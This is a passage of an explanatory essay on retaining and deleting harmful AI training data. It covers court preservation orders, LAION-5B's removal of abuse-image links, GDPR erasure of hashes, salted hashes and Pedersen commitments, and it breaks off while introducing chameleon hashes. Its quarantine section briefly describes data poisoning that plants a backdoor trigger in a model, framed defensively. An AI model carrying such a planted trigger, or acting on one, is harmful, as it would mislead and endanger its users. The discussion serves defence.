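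The dilemma now seems less severe, because Stein set aside Wang's order in February 2026. He held that OpenAI had not revealed legal advice by saying it no longer used the data. Still, an append-only log entry from 2022 could have recorded the date of the deletion, the files involved and any reason the company chose to give, though it would not have established what the lawyers advised.

Courts sometimes order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. The best-known such order in AI concerns chatbot outputs, but a court could issue a similar one for training data. The New York Times and other news publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

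On May 13, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025), in *Order*, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or privacy laws might require it. District Judge Stein upheld the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on September 26, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, but not those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, wherever the users were. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright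 litigation* reports that Stein later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs.

An order like Wang's would stop a developer from destroying a poisoned or pirated file, but not from taking it out of the training set. The developer could move the file to separate storage, as OpenAI did with the logs. People who had asked for deletion might reasonably feel that they hadn't gotten what they asked for.

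The EU AI Act contains a longer preservation duty, which requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. The documentation must describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The duty doesn't cover the data itself, although regulators can demand access to datasets when they need it for their work. A developer can therefore delete someone's file and still keep a description of the dataset it belonged to, ideally one that doesn't identify the person.

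### Quarantine

Of the data in the table, poisoned samples have the strongest case for being kept in quarantine, because a developer can usually possess them lawfully and engineers have several uses for them. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, such as an odd phrase in a user's question. The engineers need the poisoned sample to identify the trigger, to test whether a retrained model still responds to it, and to search other datasets for reworded versions, which would have different hashes. If the police investigate, the sample is also evidence, especially when a hash in an append-only record shows that it is the same file the developer originally collected.

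The main danger is that somebody trains on the sample again. To prevent this, the developer can encrypt the sample, limit access to it and make the data pipeline reject any file with the same hash. The developer should also delete the sample once nobody needs it, because a forgotten folder of poisoned documents could easily end up in a future dataset.

CSAM can't go into the same folder. The copy that a US provider keeps after making a report is for investigators, so the provider can't use it to debug a filter or show it to an auditor. For most purposes, the developer has only the hash and the record of the report.

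A single rule for all harmful data would therefore fail. A developer that kept all removed data for ten years would break the law if it knew that even one of the stored images was illegal. If it instead destroyed everything immediately, it would lose the samples it needs to investigate a poisoning attack, and it might also violate a court order or the duty to preserve what it had reported to NCMEC.

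Some items fall under several rules. An attacker could hide a trigger in a document that contains a stranger's medical history, or in an image of abuse. Criminal law requires the developer to remove the image, even though the engineers lose their sample of the trigger. They might be able to remove the personal details from the medical document and keep the trigger. If they can't, the developer has to weigh the person's right to erasure against any legal reason for keeping the document as evidence.

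A file's status can also change after the developer quarantines it, for instance when a lawsuit begins or a court lifts a preservation order. An append-only record can handle this because each decision is added as a new entry. But the developer has to keep the file itself in storage that allows deletion.

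## What happened when illegal images had to be removed from LAION-5B?

The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion image addresses with captions. Some of the addresses led to child sexual abuse material. When LAION had to remove these entries, it could find them without opening any images because it had already computed hashes for another purpose. But people had already copied the old list, and they could identify the removed entries by comparing it with a cleaned one.

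LAION had tried to keep such material out by using an AI model to check the pictures against keywords. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that some of the keywords made little sense, such as "underaged", a legal concept that such a model can barely recognise. He thought LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child protection organisation. LAION's lead engineer wrote in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

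### How Stanford found the links

Thiel began looking for abuse images in September 2023, after an outside tip. Because US law bars most researchers from viewing or possessing such images, he sent web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each picture and compares its perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, with those of known abuse images. Thiel passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff can legally view them.

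His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), describes several other automated searches that turned up more candidates. In all he found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. About 30% of the addresses he checked no longer worked, so people who had downloaded the pictures earlier probably had more than he found. He told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

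LAION heard about the report from Bloomberg a day before it came out. It withdrew LAION-5B and the older LAION-400M on December 19, 2023, so its own copies were offline by the time the report was published. In its notice, LAION (2023) wrote that, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it considered immediate deletion a duty under Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure. LAION later complained that Stanford should have warned it weeks earlier.

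Thiel could do this study only because the list was public. He suspected that other companies' image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside those companies could check their training data.

### Matching hashes instead of opening pictures

LAION then had to find the illegal entries among 5.85 billion. Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default, and at that speed, checking the whole list would have taken about 37 years.

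LAION had already hashed the images in March 2023 to guard against the domain-buying attack that Carlini and colleagues had described. Identical files produce the same hash, so LAION could compare its hashes with child protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images and delete any entry that matched.

C3P supplied 14 million hashes, and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) supplied 2.2 million. Thiel provided a much shorter list. In its announcement of the cleaned dataset, LAION (2024) published a log of the results:

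| Date in 2024 | Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| March 26 | IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| April 24 | Thiel, Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The three counts add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the total as 2,236 links. The extra 625 matches are presumably repeats, since a link could match more than one list and Stanford had used C3P's information.

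The overlap can't be complete, because C3P and the IWF together account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. At least 1,089 therefore matched only Thiel's list. Either the two organisations' 16.2 million hashes missed many illegal files, or Thiel's list included harmless ones, or both are true.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to potential abuse images known to its partners. That is too strong, because LAION could match only exact copies, and websites often resize or recompress their pictures, as they had with Conceptual Captions. The lists also could not include images that nobody had reported. According to the log, Thiel supplied 3,114 hashes, close to the number of suspected images in his report, but they matched only 1,714 links. If the hashes came from those images, many of the files had probably changed since LAION hashed them, so the matching missed them.

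LAION's claim that many of the 2,236 links no longer worked is better supported. Stanford had confirmed 1,008 as live in December 2023, so LAION estimates that the other 1,228 or so were already dead.

A match can also be a false alarm. When researchers ran part of another image collection through PhotoDNA for *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), they got 92 matches. They removed them all but thought most were probably mistakes, because a second detection system had flagged none of them. LAION couldn't check its own matches without opening the links. It made sense to remove every match, because losing a few hundred harmless links would barely affect a list of billions.

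LAION could inspect a second group of links because the pictures were legal to view. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found ordinary family photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset and sent LAION 399 links. LAION confirmed private information in only some of them but removed any that matched.

### Comparing the old list with the new one

Thiel had begun the project expecting to find the illegal links and get them removed. He became less optimistic when he considered how developers share datasets. They often keep datasets in a version control system, which saves each version and shows every change between versions. This normally lets anyone check what a maintainer has altered, but here the change log would have been a list of a few thousand addresses of abuse images. Even if LAION had published no change log, anyone with the old version of the dataset could have produced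 the same list by comparing it with the new one.

In December 2023 Thiel therefore thought that LAION's datasets should be scrapped, or at least "substantially reformulated". LAION chose to hide the illegal links among many more deletions. It used automated filters to select about 65 million entries, 1.1% of the list, and removed them together with the 2,236 matches, so about one in every 29,000 removed entries was a suspect link. LAION released the result on August 30, 2024, as Re-LAION-5B research. A stricter version, Re-LAION-5B research-safe, leaves out about 176 million entries, or about 79,000 for each suspect link.

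The three parts of the original LAION-5B held 5.86 billion entries by Carlini and colleagues' count, while LAION's pages for the research version show about 5.5 billion. The filters account for only 65 million of the roughly 330 million missing entries.

LAION says the difference between the versions is "safe to use" because the illegal links are mixed in with irrelevant ones. About one in 29,000 of the 65 million removed links is suspect, and any such link may well be dead. But only about one in 2.6 million links in LAION's original list was suspect, so suspect links are about 90 times more common among the removed links.

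Relying on the ratio also means assuming that nothing else distinguishes the suspect links from the others. LAION's announcement describes no test of that assumption, and LAION can't hide the links better now because both versions are already public. Hiding the suspect links among others was much better than publishing a bare list of changes, but LAION hasn't shown that it was "safe".

Removing the pictures from the web offers better protection, because a list of dead links is of little use. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the links to C3P and to its US counterpart, NCMEC, and removal of the source material was under way. Removal can be slow. LAION found it worrying that about 1,000 links to known material still worked more than a year after it assembled the list.

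The same difficulty will return with each update. Child protection organisations keep adding hashes, but Re-LAION-5B is based on what they knew in July 2024. If LAION later removed only a dozen newly discovered links, anyone could find them by comparing the two versions. To prevent this, LAION would have to delete many harmless entries at the same time, or wait and combine several removals, which would leave known illegal links in the dataset for longer.

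### Copies, subsets and models

LAION could clean its own list, but it could only post a notice asking people who had already downloaded the list to delete or clean their copies. Carlini and colleagues had measured at least 13 downloads a month across the three parts of LAION-5B. People who download the new version must give their affiliation, so LAION should at least be able to warn them if another problem is found.

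LAION advises people who still have the old dataset to compare it with Re-LAION-5B and delete every entry missing from the new list, which they can do without learning which entries were illegal. If they downloaded the images, they have to delete those files too, since removing a link from the list leaves the image on the disk. Nobody seems to know how many people have cleaned their copies. Thiel told Hendrix that the legal position of someone with a thousand illegal images among almost six billion was unclear.

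Other people had also uploaded copies of the list. The hosting site Hugging Face has disabled at least one of them and replaced it with a notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, which directs visitors to the cleaned version.

Researchers had also built smaller datasets from LAION-5B. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on one of these, LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of pictures that a model scored as attractive. LAION took down the derived datasets it knew about. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) still describes LAION-Aesthetics as widely used for training. Newer projects can start from the clean list, as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) did for its 19 million images. But a subset copied before December 2023 will keep any illegal links it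 contained until its owner removes them.

Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models", and that people had probably built thousands of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In response to his Stanford report, Stability AI said that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. According to the report, the illegal images probably had some influence on what the models could produce, especially where the same image appeared repeatedly. How much they contributed was uncertain, since a model can also produce such images by combining legal ones.

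Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned list. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. In the same article, Thiel praised LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" still in circulation.

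That hasn't happened. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face was still hosting copies of version 1.5 that other users had uploaded. One uploader points out that the copy's hash matches that of the file Runway removed. A hosting site could use the same hash to block exact copies, but Kale and colleagues note that this method misses models with even minor modifications. They also report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which people can run and alter on their own computers.

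The clean-up also made it harder to tell which models had used the old data. In November 2024, LAION's page for the multilingual part of LAION-5B said that access was disabled but still listed models trained on the dataset, so readers could see which models might be affected. Since then, a cleaned list has replaced at least one of the old lists at the same web address. By March 2026, LAION's page for the cleaned version of LAION-400M listed a model as trained on that version, although the model had last been updated in May 2024, months before LAION announced its first cleaned list. A reader could easily conclude that the developers had used the cleaned data.

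### If the list had been permanent

If LAION had written all 5.85 billion addresses to a public blockchain in 2022, Thiel could still have studied them, and LAION could still have matched the same hashes. But LAION could not have withdrawn the list in December 2023, so his report would have drawn attention to illegal links still available from their original source. Everyone running a full copy of the blockchain would have been storing the links too, which the UK guidance on illegal images also covers.

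LAION could still have added an entry telling users to ignore certain links. An entry listing only the 2,236 matches would have been a permanent, official index of suspected abuse images. If the entry had listed all 65 million deletions, users who followed it would have had much the same dataset as Re-LAION-5B, but everyone else could have kept using the original.

A permanent list might have made little difference to a determined offender, because copies of LAION-5B were circulating anyway. It would have mattered more to ordinary researchers, who usually take whatever the official source offers, and to people who wanted their own pictures removed. According to the original paper, *LAION-5B* (2022), these people could ask the website hosting a picture to delete it, which would automatically remove it from the dataset because the dataset held only a link, or they could ask LAION to remove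 the link. With a permanent list, they could only have asked the website. That can be of little help. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes someone who found their own medical records through LAION-5B. One of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible.

A permanent record without addresses could have been useful. LAION could have published a Merkle root for each version of the list, and model developers could have recorded which root they had trained on. Those records would have distinguished models trained on the original list from models trained on the cleaned one, even after LAION deleted the original. A log with a separate hash for each deleted address would have been riskier because, unless LAION salted the hashes, anyone who guessed an address could check whether it had been in the dataset.

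## Is it enough to keep only a hash of the deleted data?

Keeping only a hash is enough for a lot of training data, but often not for personal data, because people can sometimes work out which data a hash came from. A developer can safely delete a poisoned page of code and leave its hash in the log. But if the deleted page was about a named patient, anyone with a copy of it could use the hash to show that it had been in the dataset, so the hash may count as personal data too.

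A developer can use a salt, encryption or a commitment to make the remaining entry harder to link to the deleted item. But once nobody can link the two, the developer can't use the entry to recognise the item if it turns up again, or to prove which item they removed.

### What the right to erasure covers

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data in several situations, such as when it no longer needs the data, when they withdraw the consent it relied on, or when it used the data unlawfully. The organisation may keep what it needs for a legal duty or claim. The regulation doesn't define "erasure", and it makes no exception for data stored in a form that is hard to change.

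The law defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, and it does not cover anonymous information. A developer that deletes a page and keeps its hash could therefore argue that the hash was never personal data, or that it became anonymous once the page was gone.

The legal scholar Michèle Finck studied this problem in 2019 for STOA, the European Parliament's technology panel. According to the summary of her study in EPTA's *Blockchain and the General Data Protection Regulation*, the GDPR is based on the assumption that somebody can change or erase data when the law requires it, while blockchains are designed to make this hard for any single party. Finck noted that merely storing personal data counts as processing it, so the law applies for as long as a ledger entry exists. She also noted that data is either personal or not under the law, although in practice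 some data is easier to trace to a person than other data. Lawyers were still debating whether hashed and encrypted data counted as personal.

In *Blockchain and the GDPR* (2018), France's data protection regulator, CNIL, accepted that a ledger's users could "come closer" to compliance by recording a commitment, a keyed hash or encrypted data, and later blocking access to the underlying data. It said the effects would not be "strictly identical" to erasure and wanted further examination of whether they satisfied the law. CNIL was more positive about commitments, and Bloomberg Law's *French Guidance Takes First Steps Applying GDPR to Blockchain* quotes its view that destroying a commitment's secret value is "sufficient to anonymize the cryptographic commitment".

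*A Systematic Literature Review of the Tension between the GDPR and Public Blockchain Systems* (Belen-Saglam, Altuncu and colleagues, 2022) examined 114 papers, 53 of which discussed the right to erasure. The most common remedy they proposed was to keep the data off-chain, put its hash on-chain and delete the data on request. The papers disagreed on whether the remaining hash was anonymous. One argued that even hashed health records were, because nobody can turn a hash back into a record. Others replied that an attacker can hash a list of likely records and look for a match.

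Regulators disagreed too. According to Belen-Saglam and colleagues, Spain's authority held that whether a hash was personal data depended on who was involved and what kind of data it was. The UK's regulator once took a similar view of data under a pseudonym (a code in place of a name), but later decided that using a pseudonym was only a security measure and that the data remained personal.

### What the 2026 guidelines require

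The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settled part of this argument on July 7, 2026, when it adopted the final version of *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*. The law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes from the draft that the EDPB had put out for public consultation in 2025.

The European Data Protection Board says that a hash of personal data is still personal data, even if it is salted, and so is encrypted data. Organisations cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for not deleting data, because they choose the technology and should plan for deletion before they start. Those that don't may have to delete the whole blockchain. Organisations also cannot assume that they can keep personal data for as long as the ledger exists.

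The Board accepts that it may not be feasible to remove a single entry from a blockchain. In that case, when someone makes a valid erasure request, the organisation must be able to make the entry anonymous by erasing any off-chain data that people could realistically use to link it to that person. The entry is then meaningless by itself but can still be used to check other entries. In the earlier example of four documents under one root, the developer could keep the third document's hash so that the fourth remained provable, but only if nobody could link that hash to the person.

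The guidelines are less clear about which form of entry to use. In one passage, the Board recommends recording only a "proof of existence", such as a commitment or a keyed hash. Later it advises against putting hashed or encrypted personal data on a blockchain, because erasing it is so difficult. That warning doesn't mention commitments, so they seem the safest choice for someone who has to use a blockchain. The Board suggests first considering whether another tool would work.

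The EDPB also declined to certify any method in advance. Some respondents to the draft guidelines wanted it to recognise particular cryptographic techniques as fully compliant. In its consultation report, the EDPB (2026) listed these requests among misinterpretations of the guidelines, along with the view that a blockchain's immutability overrides the GDPR.

Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, and a developer's own transparency log might not count as a blockchain at all. But the GDPR still applies to any personal data in that log. CNIL regarded a private blockchain controlled by one organisation as an ordinary database that poses no special difficulty in complying. The developer therefore has less excuse for not complying, since it can delete an entry without asking anyone else, though doing so would break the log's proofs.

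Slaughter and May criticised the Board for giving no examples of compliant uses of public blockchains. It also wanted more guidance on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous, especially after a 2025 court ruling complicated the question.

### Anonymous to whom?

The ruling concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After Banco Popular collapsed, the SRB collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms, without having told the commenters that it would. Several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, and the dispute became the case *EDPS v SRB*.

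The Court of Justice (2025) held that data under a pseudonym is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". A recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people may be able to treat the data as anonymous. But the SRB could identify them, so it should have told them that Deloitte would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too.

By the same reasoning, a salted hash in a public log could be personal data for the developer who has the salt and anonymous for a stranger who only reads the log. If the developer later destroyed the document and the salt, the hash might become anonymous for everyone.

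That argument is weaker for a plain hash, and the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) helps to show why. The Board adopted the draft on the same day as the final blockchain guidelines, and Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until October 30. Under the draft, the chance of identifying someone from anonymous data must be insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero. If an organisation is likely to pass data to someone who could identify the people in it, the data is personal for that recipient and indirectly for the organisation too. A developer that publishes a log passes it to everyone, including anyone who could identify the people in it.

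Many of those readers could also get the deleted page. Common Crawl's archives are public, so anyone could download the crawl the developer used, hash its pages and look for matches in the log. The hashes would differ if the developer had trimmed or rewritten the pages first, but a determined reader could repeat those steps if the developer had published its cleaning software, as some open projects do. Deleting the developer's own copy would not make such a hash anonymous.

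A match might reveal only that the page was in the dataset, but that can be enough to disclose personal information. The EDPB gives the example of a dataset about members of a rowing club, where learning that Alex's data was included shows that Alex belongs to the club. If a dataset came from a support forum for people with a particular illness, a match could reveal someone's diagnosis.

Two other parts of the draft make permanent logs harder to defend. A dataset is anonymous only if every person in it is protected. If some records are identifiable and the organisation doesn't handle them separately, the GDPR applies to the whole dataset, so a few guessable hashes could bring a log of millions under the law. Anonymous data can also become identifiable later. The EDPB expects identification to get easier over time, and says AI agents will probably reduce its cost. If that happens, a developer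 can withdraw an ordinary file, but not a log that thousands of people have copied.

### Guessing what a plain hash stands for

The simplest of the four forms is a hash of the data alone. An attacker can recover the data from the hash only by guessing, so the protection depends on how many possibilities there are to try.

Suppose an entry contains the hash of a ten-digit phone number. There are ten billion possible numbers, so an attacker whose computer calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds and find the one that matches. The strength of the hash function makes no difference, because the attacker is guessing the input rather than breaking the function.

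Whole documents are usually much harder to guess, but some consist mostly of standard text. For example, a clinic's form letter might vary only in the patient's name and date of birth. With 100,000 surnames, 1,000 first names and a century of birthdays, there are about 3.7 trillion possible letters. An attacker testing a billion a second could try them all in about an hour. An attacker who already suspected a particular person would need to try only that person's name and birthday.

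Deleting the hash from the log might not help. If the third document's hash is deleted in the four-document example, an attacker who knows the other three hashes can still guess the text, hash it, combine the result with the neighbouring hashes and check whether this produces the published root. A public log's inclusion proofs contain these neighbouring hashes. Each guess takes three hashes instead of one, so searching all the phone numbers takes thirty seconds. In a tree the size of Olmo 3's final training mix, each guess would take about 33 hashes and the whole search five and a half minutes. To prevent such guessing, the developer has to disguise the data before putting it into the tree.

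The European Data Protection Board says organisations should generally not rely on unsalted hashes to protect personal data on a public blockchain. For data that isn't about anyone, such as a poisoned code file, it may do no harm if someone guesses the original from its hash.

### Adding a secret salt

A developer can defeat the search by combining each item with a random salt before hashing it. A 256-bit salt has about 10^77 possible values. To test a single phone number, an attacker who doesn't know the salt would have to try that number with every possible salt. At a billion hashes a second, this would take about 4 × 10^60 years.

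The salt has to be secret, since anyone who could read it could again find the phone number in ten seconds. Websites often store a salt beside each user's hashed password so that an attacker can't search for everyone's password at once, but doing the same here wouldn't protect the phone number.

Each document also needs its own salt. If a developer used one salt for the entire log, destroying it to prevent someone from guessing a deleted document's contents would also make it impossible to check the remaining documents against their hashes. A keyed hash, which uses a secret key instead of a salt, has the same problem if one key covers the whole log. Separate 256-bit salts for the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's final mix would take up about 124 gigabytes. Calculating each salt from a master key and the document's number would save this space, but the developer could then recalculate any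 salt it had deleted.

Recording a document takes three steps, and deleting it takes two:

1. The developer generates a random salt and stores it with the document in private, editable storage.
2. It hashes the salt and the document together and puts only the result in the permanent log.
3. To show an auditor that the document is in the log, it reveals the document and the salt, and the auditor repeats the calculation.
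4. To delete the document, it destroys every copy of the text and the salt.
5. It leaves the hash in the log, where the proofs for other documents still need it.

After step 4, someone who finds the same page on the web can't tell whether it was in the dataset. The European Data Protection Board agrees that the hash should then no longer be linkable to the original data, as long as the hash function hasn't been broken and nobody has leaked the salt.

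The developer now has to delete a 32-byte salt instead of a document that might exist in several processed versions. It must also remove the salt from backups, and it can't take back a salt that it gave to an auditor in step 3, so each disclosure makes a later deletion less certain. If the developer accidentally lost all its salts, it could no longer prove what any of the log entries stood for, even though the log was intact.

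### Encrypting the data and deleting the key

Unlike hashing, encryption preserves the data. The developer scrambles a document with a key and records the scrambled version, and anyone with the key can recover every word. To "delete" the document, the developer destroys the key.

Encrypting each document under a different key is useful for ordinary storage. Destroying one key makes every encrypted copy of that document unreadable, including those on forgotten backup tapes. Destroying the key doesn't affect unencrypted copies, such as text that a developer has already packed for training.

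The method is riskier on a permanent public ledger because everyone who copies the ledger has the full encrypted text and could read it if they later found an old copy of the key or broke the cipher. The European Data Protection Board warns that even perfectly implemented encryption "will be overtaken by time" if the organisation keeps the blockchain forever. Its draft on anonymisation distinguishes encryption from anonymisation because encryption is meant to be reversible.

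Belen-Saglam and colleagues report that CNIL did not regard destroying the key as actual erasure. Some researchers in their review worried about advances in computing, including quantum computers, which threaten commonly used public-key encryption. Others saw a difficulty when many people need the key to read the data, because the organisation has to be sure that they have all destroyed it.

There is rarely a good reason to put encrypted training documents in the permanent record. Encrypted text is about as long as the original, so the log would be enormous. An encrypted abuse image would be especially dangerous, since anyone who obtained the key could recover the picture. A hash or a commitment allows the same integrity checks without preserving the content.

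### A commitment that nobody can reverse

A salted hash hides its input because no computer could try enough salts. With a perfectly hiding commitment, once the developer has deleted the secret number used to create it, the published value gives no information about the document, even to somebody with unlimited computing power.

The best-known scheme of this kind is the Pedersen commitment. Its users first agree on a large mathematical group, which is a set of elements that they can multiply together without ever leaving the set. The number of elements is a prime, q, with about 77 digits. They also agree on two elements, g and h. The developer then hashes the document to get a number m, picks a random number r between 0 and q − 1, and publishes the commitment C (not to be confused with the earlier document C):

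```
C = g^m × h^r
```

The developer can later prove which document the commitment was made from by revealing the document and r, which lets anyone repeat the calculation. As long as r exists, anyone who has it can also test guesses about the document, as with a salt.

When r is gone, guessing no longer works. Every element of the group except 1 can generate all the others, so h is some power of g. Call it g^x. The commitment is then g^(m + xr). For any other document, with a different number m′, there is exactly one random number r′ that would have given the same commitment:

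```
r′ = r + (m − m′) / x     (mod q)
```

The developer chose r at random, so that other number was just as likely. Every possible value of m therefore fits the published commitment equally well.

A toy version shows this in small numbers. Multiply as usual, but keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, and let g = 2 and h = 8. The powers of 2 then repeat after 11 steps, so q is 11, and x is 3 because 8 = 2^3. Suppose the developer commits to m = 5 and happens to pick r = 4:

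```
m = 5, r = 4:   2^5 × 8^4 = 131,072       remainder 18
m = 0, r = 2:   2^0 × 8^2 = 64            remainder 18
m = 1, r = 9:   2^1 × 8^9 = 268,435,456   remainder 18
```

Someone who sees only the published 18 can't tell whether m was 5, 0, 1 or any of the other eight possible values, because each fits with its own r.

In the toy version, this lets the developer cheat by publishing 18 and later claiming that m was 0, because x is easy to find (it is 3). In a group of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to find x, and without x the developer can't calculate the r′ it would need. A dishonest developer might try to pick x first and calculate h from it, so designers derive h from public text by a method that everyone can repeat.

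If somebody builds a large enough quantum computer, it could find x, and a dishonest developer could use x to swap one document for another in old commitments. The deleted documents would still be hidden. If the ledger stored encrypted documents instead, a future attack on the encryption would expose them. For an entry that may stay public for a century, it is probably better to risk making the evidence unreliable than to risk harming people by exposing the deleted documents.

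A long salt gives nearly the same protection. Suppose an attacker with unlimited computing power had the 256-bit hash of a phone number with a 256-bit salt, and tried every salt with every number. If the hash function behaves as if it were random, about 37% of the wrong numbers would not produce that hash with any salt, so the attacker could rule them out. No real computer could complete this search. The practical advantage of the commitment is that nobody has to trust the hash function to keep the document hidden.

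The European Data Protection Board calls a perfectly hiding commitment "useless" once the organisation has deleted the original data and the secret number, because nobody can then recover or recognise the data. This agrees with the view CNIL took in 2018 and is stronger than what the Board says about hashes or encryption.

A commitment protects only the value inside it. If the same log entry includes the page's web address, and that address contains the person's name, the commitment doesn't hide their identity. OriginBlame's author IDs could cause the same problem because the tool computes them from names and email addresses. Unless that calculation includes a secret, anyone with a list of likely contributors could repeat it and find their entries. The developer needs to keep such details out of the permanent record or put them in separate commitments.

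### Recognising a file or forgetting it

Suppose a developer deletes a poisoned page, but the page remains on the web and the crawler collects it again. With a plain hash, the pipeline can recognise an exact copy and reject it, as LAION did with the lists from child protection organisations. If the developer kept only a salted hash and destroyed the salt, the pipeline could not recognise the page.

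People who ask for erasure have the same problem. A developer might destroy someone's page and its salt, then collect the page again a month later because it kept no record that would let its crawler skip the page. The person would have to notice and ask again, so it could be in their interest for the developer to keep enough information to recognize the page.

| What remains | Can an outsider test guesses? | Can the developer recognise the item? | What could expose the item later |
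|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes | Yes | A good guess or a surviving copy |
| Salted hash, with the salt kept | No | Yes | A leaked salt |
| Salted hash, with the salt deleted | No | No | Another copy of the salt, or a serious flaw in the hash function |
| Encrypted item, with the key deleted | No | No | Another copy of the key, or a broken cipher |
| Perfectly hiding commitment, with r deleted | No | No | Another copy of r |

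No kind of hash avoids this trade-off. Any test that lets a developer recognise a deleted file when it returns also lets the developer check guesses about what was deleted. The developer can only control who runs the test and how often. For instance, a separate organisation could hold the secret key and answer only five queries a second, the default speed that Thiel recalled for PhotoDNA. Trying all ten billion phone numbers would then take 63 years. But somebody with a list of 1,000 likely numbers could try them all in less than four minutes, so a speed limit protects only against broad searches.

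A sensible arrangement is to keep two records. The permanent log contains salted hashes or commitments, which the developer can disconnect from the data at any time. A separate, private blocklist, which the developer can edit, contains the hashes of items that must not return to the training data. For personal data, the blocklist should use a keyed hash, so that someone who stole the list without the key couldn't guess its contents. The hashes would still be personal data, so the developer would need a legal basis to keep them and a date to review them.

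A blocklist works better with one shared key than with a separate salt for each entry. With separate salts, the software would have to hash every new document once per entry. At a billion hashes a second, checking the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's web pool against a million salted entries would take about 112 days. With one key, the software hashes each document only once, so the hashing takes around ten seconds. The drawback of a shared key doesn't matter much here, because the developer can delete an entry from the blocklist.

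Even a well-kept blocklist of hashes stops only exact copies. For poisoned data, the developer can use a quarantined sample to search for altered versions, but it can't keep a sample of someone's data after they have asked it to destroy everything it has about them.

Destroying a salt also removes evidence. Once the salt is gone, nobody can show which document an entry stands for, even if they kept a copy of the document. The developer can no longer use the entry to prove that it removed the right item. A dishonest developer could also destroy the salt of an embarrassing document, such as a pirated book, and claim that it was complying with a privacy request. The log would look the same as it would after an honest deletion. A new entry giving the date and reason would help, but readers would have to trust whoever wrote it.

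The exceptions in Article 17 may let a developer that needs the document or its salt for a legal claim keep it until the claim is over, in storage that few people can open. The developer could also give the salt to the person whose data it is, then destroy its own copy. Only that person could later prove that their page had been in the dataset. Belen-Saglam and colleagues cite one researcher who doubted that the GDPR is meant to protect people from a key that only they hold. The European Data Protection Board hasn't said whether it agrees, and it assumes in its guidelines that nobody has kept the salt.

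## Can a ledger be built so that authorised parties can rewrite it?

Since 2017, cryptographers have designed ledgers in which the holder of a secret key can replace an old entry without changing any of the hashes that depend on it. The edit can take milliseconds, but outsiders who rely on comparing the ledger with a root they saved earlier can't detect it. The key holder can therefore falsify a training data record as easily as remove harmful data from it.

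Destroying a salt helps only if the ledger holds a hash. Sometimes the ledger contains the offending material itself, perhaps because an engineer logged a web address containing someone's name or pasted a patient's letter into a comment. On a public blockchain, a stranger can add such material on purpose. *Redactable Blockchain* (Ateniese, Magri and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack in which someone splits an illegal picture across many Bitcoin transactions, waits for the network to accept them, and then publishes a short program that reassembles it. Everyone who runs a full copy of Bitcoin's ledger would then be storing the picture.

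The network's participants could agree to abandon the affected block and everything after it, and rebuild the ledger from that point. This works for recent blocks, but Ateniese and colleagues point out that redoing the work from a five-year-old block would take about another five years. They proposed a ledger that people could edit in place instead.

### Finding a second match

Their design replaces the ordinary hash with a chameleon hash, which Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin had introduced in 2000. In its simplest form, the writer turns the entry's text into a number m, picks a random number r, and calculates:

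```
CH(m, r) = g^m × h^r      where h = g^x
```

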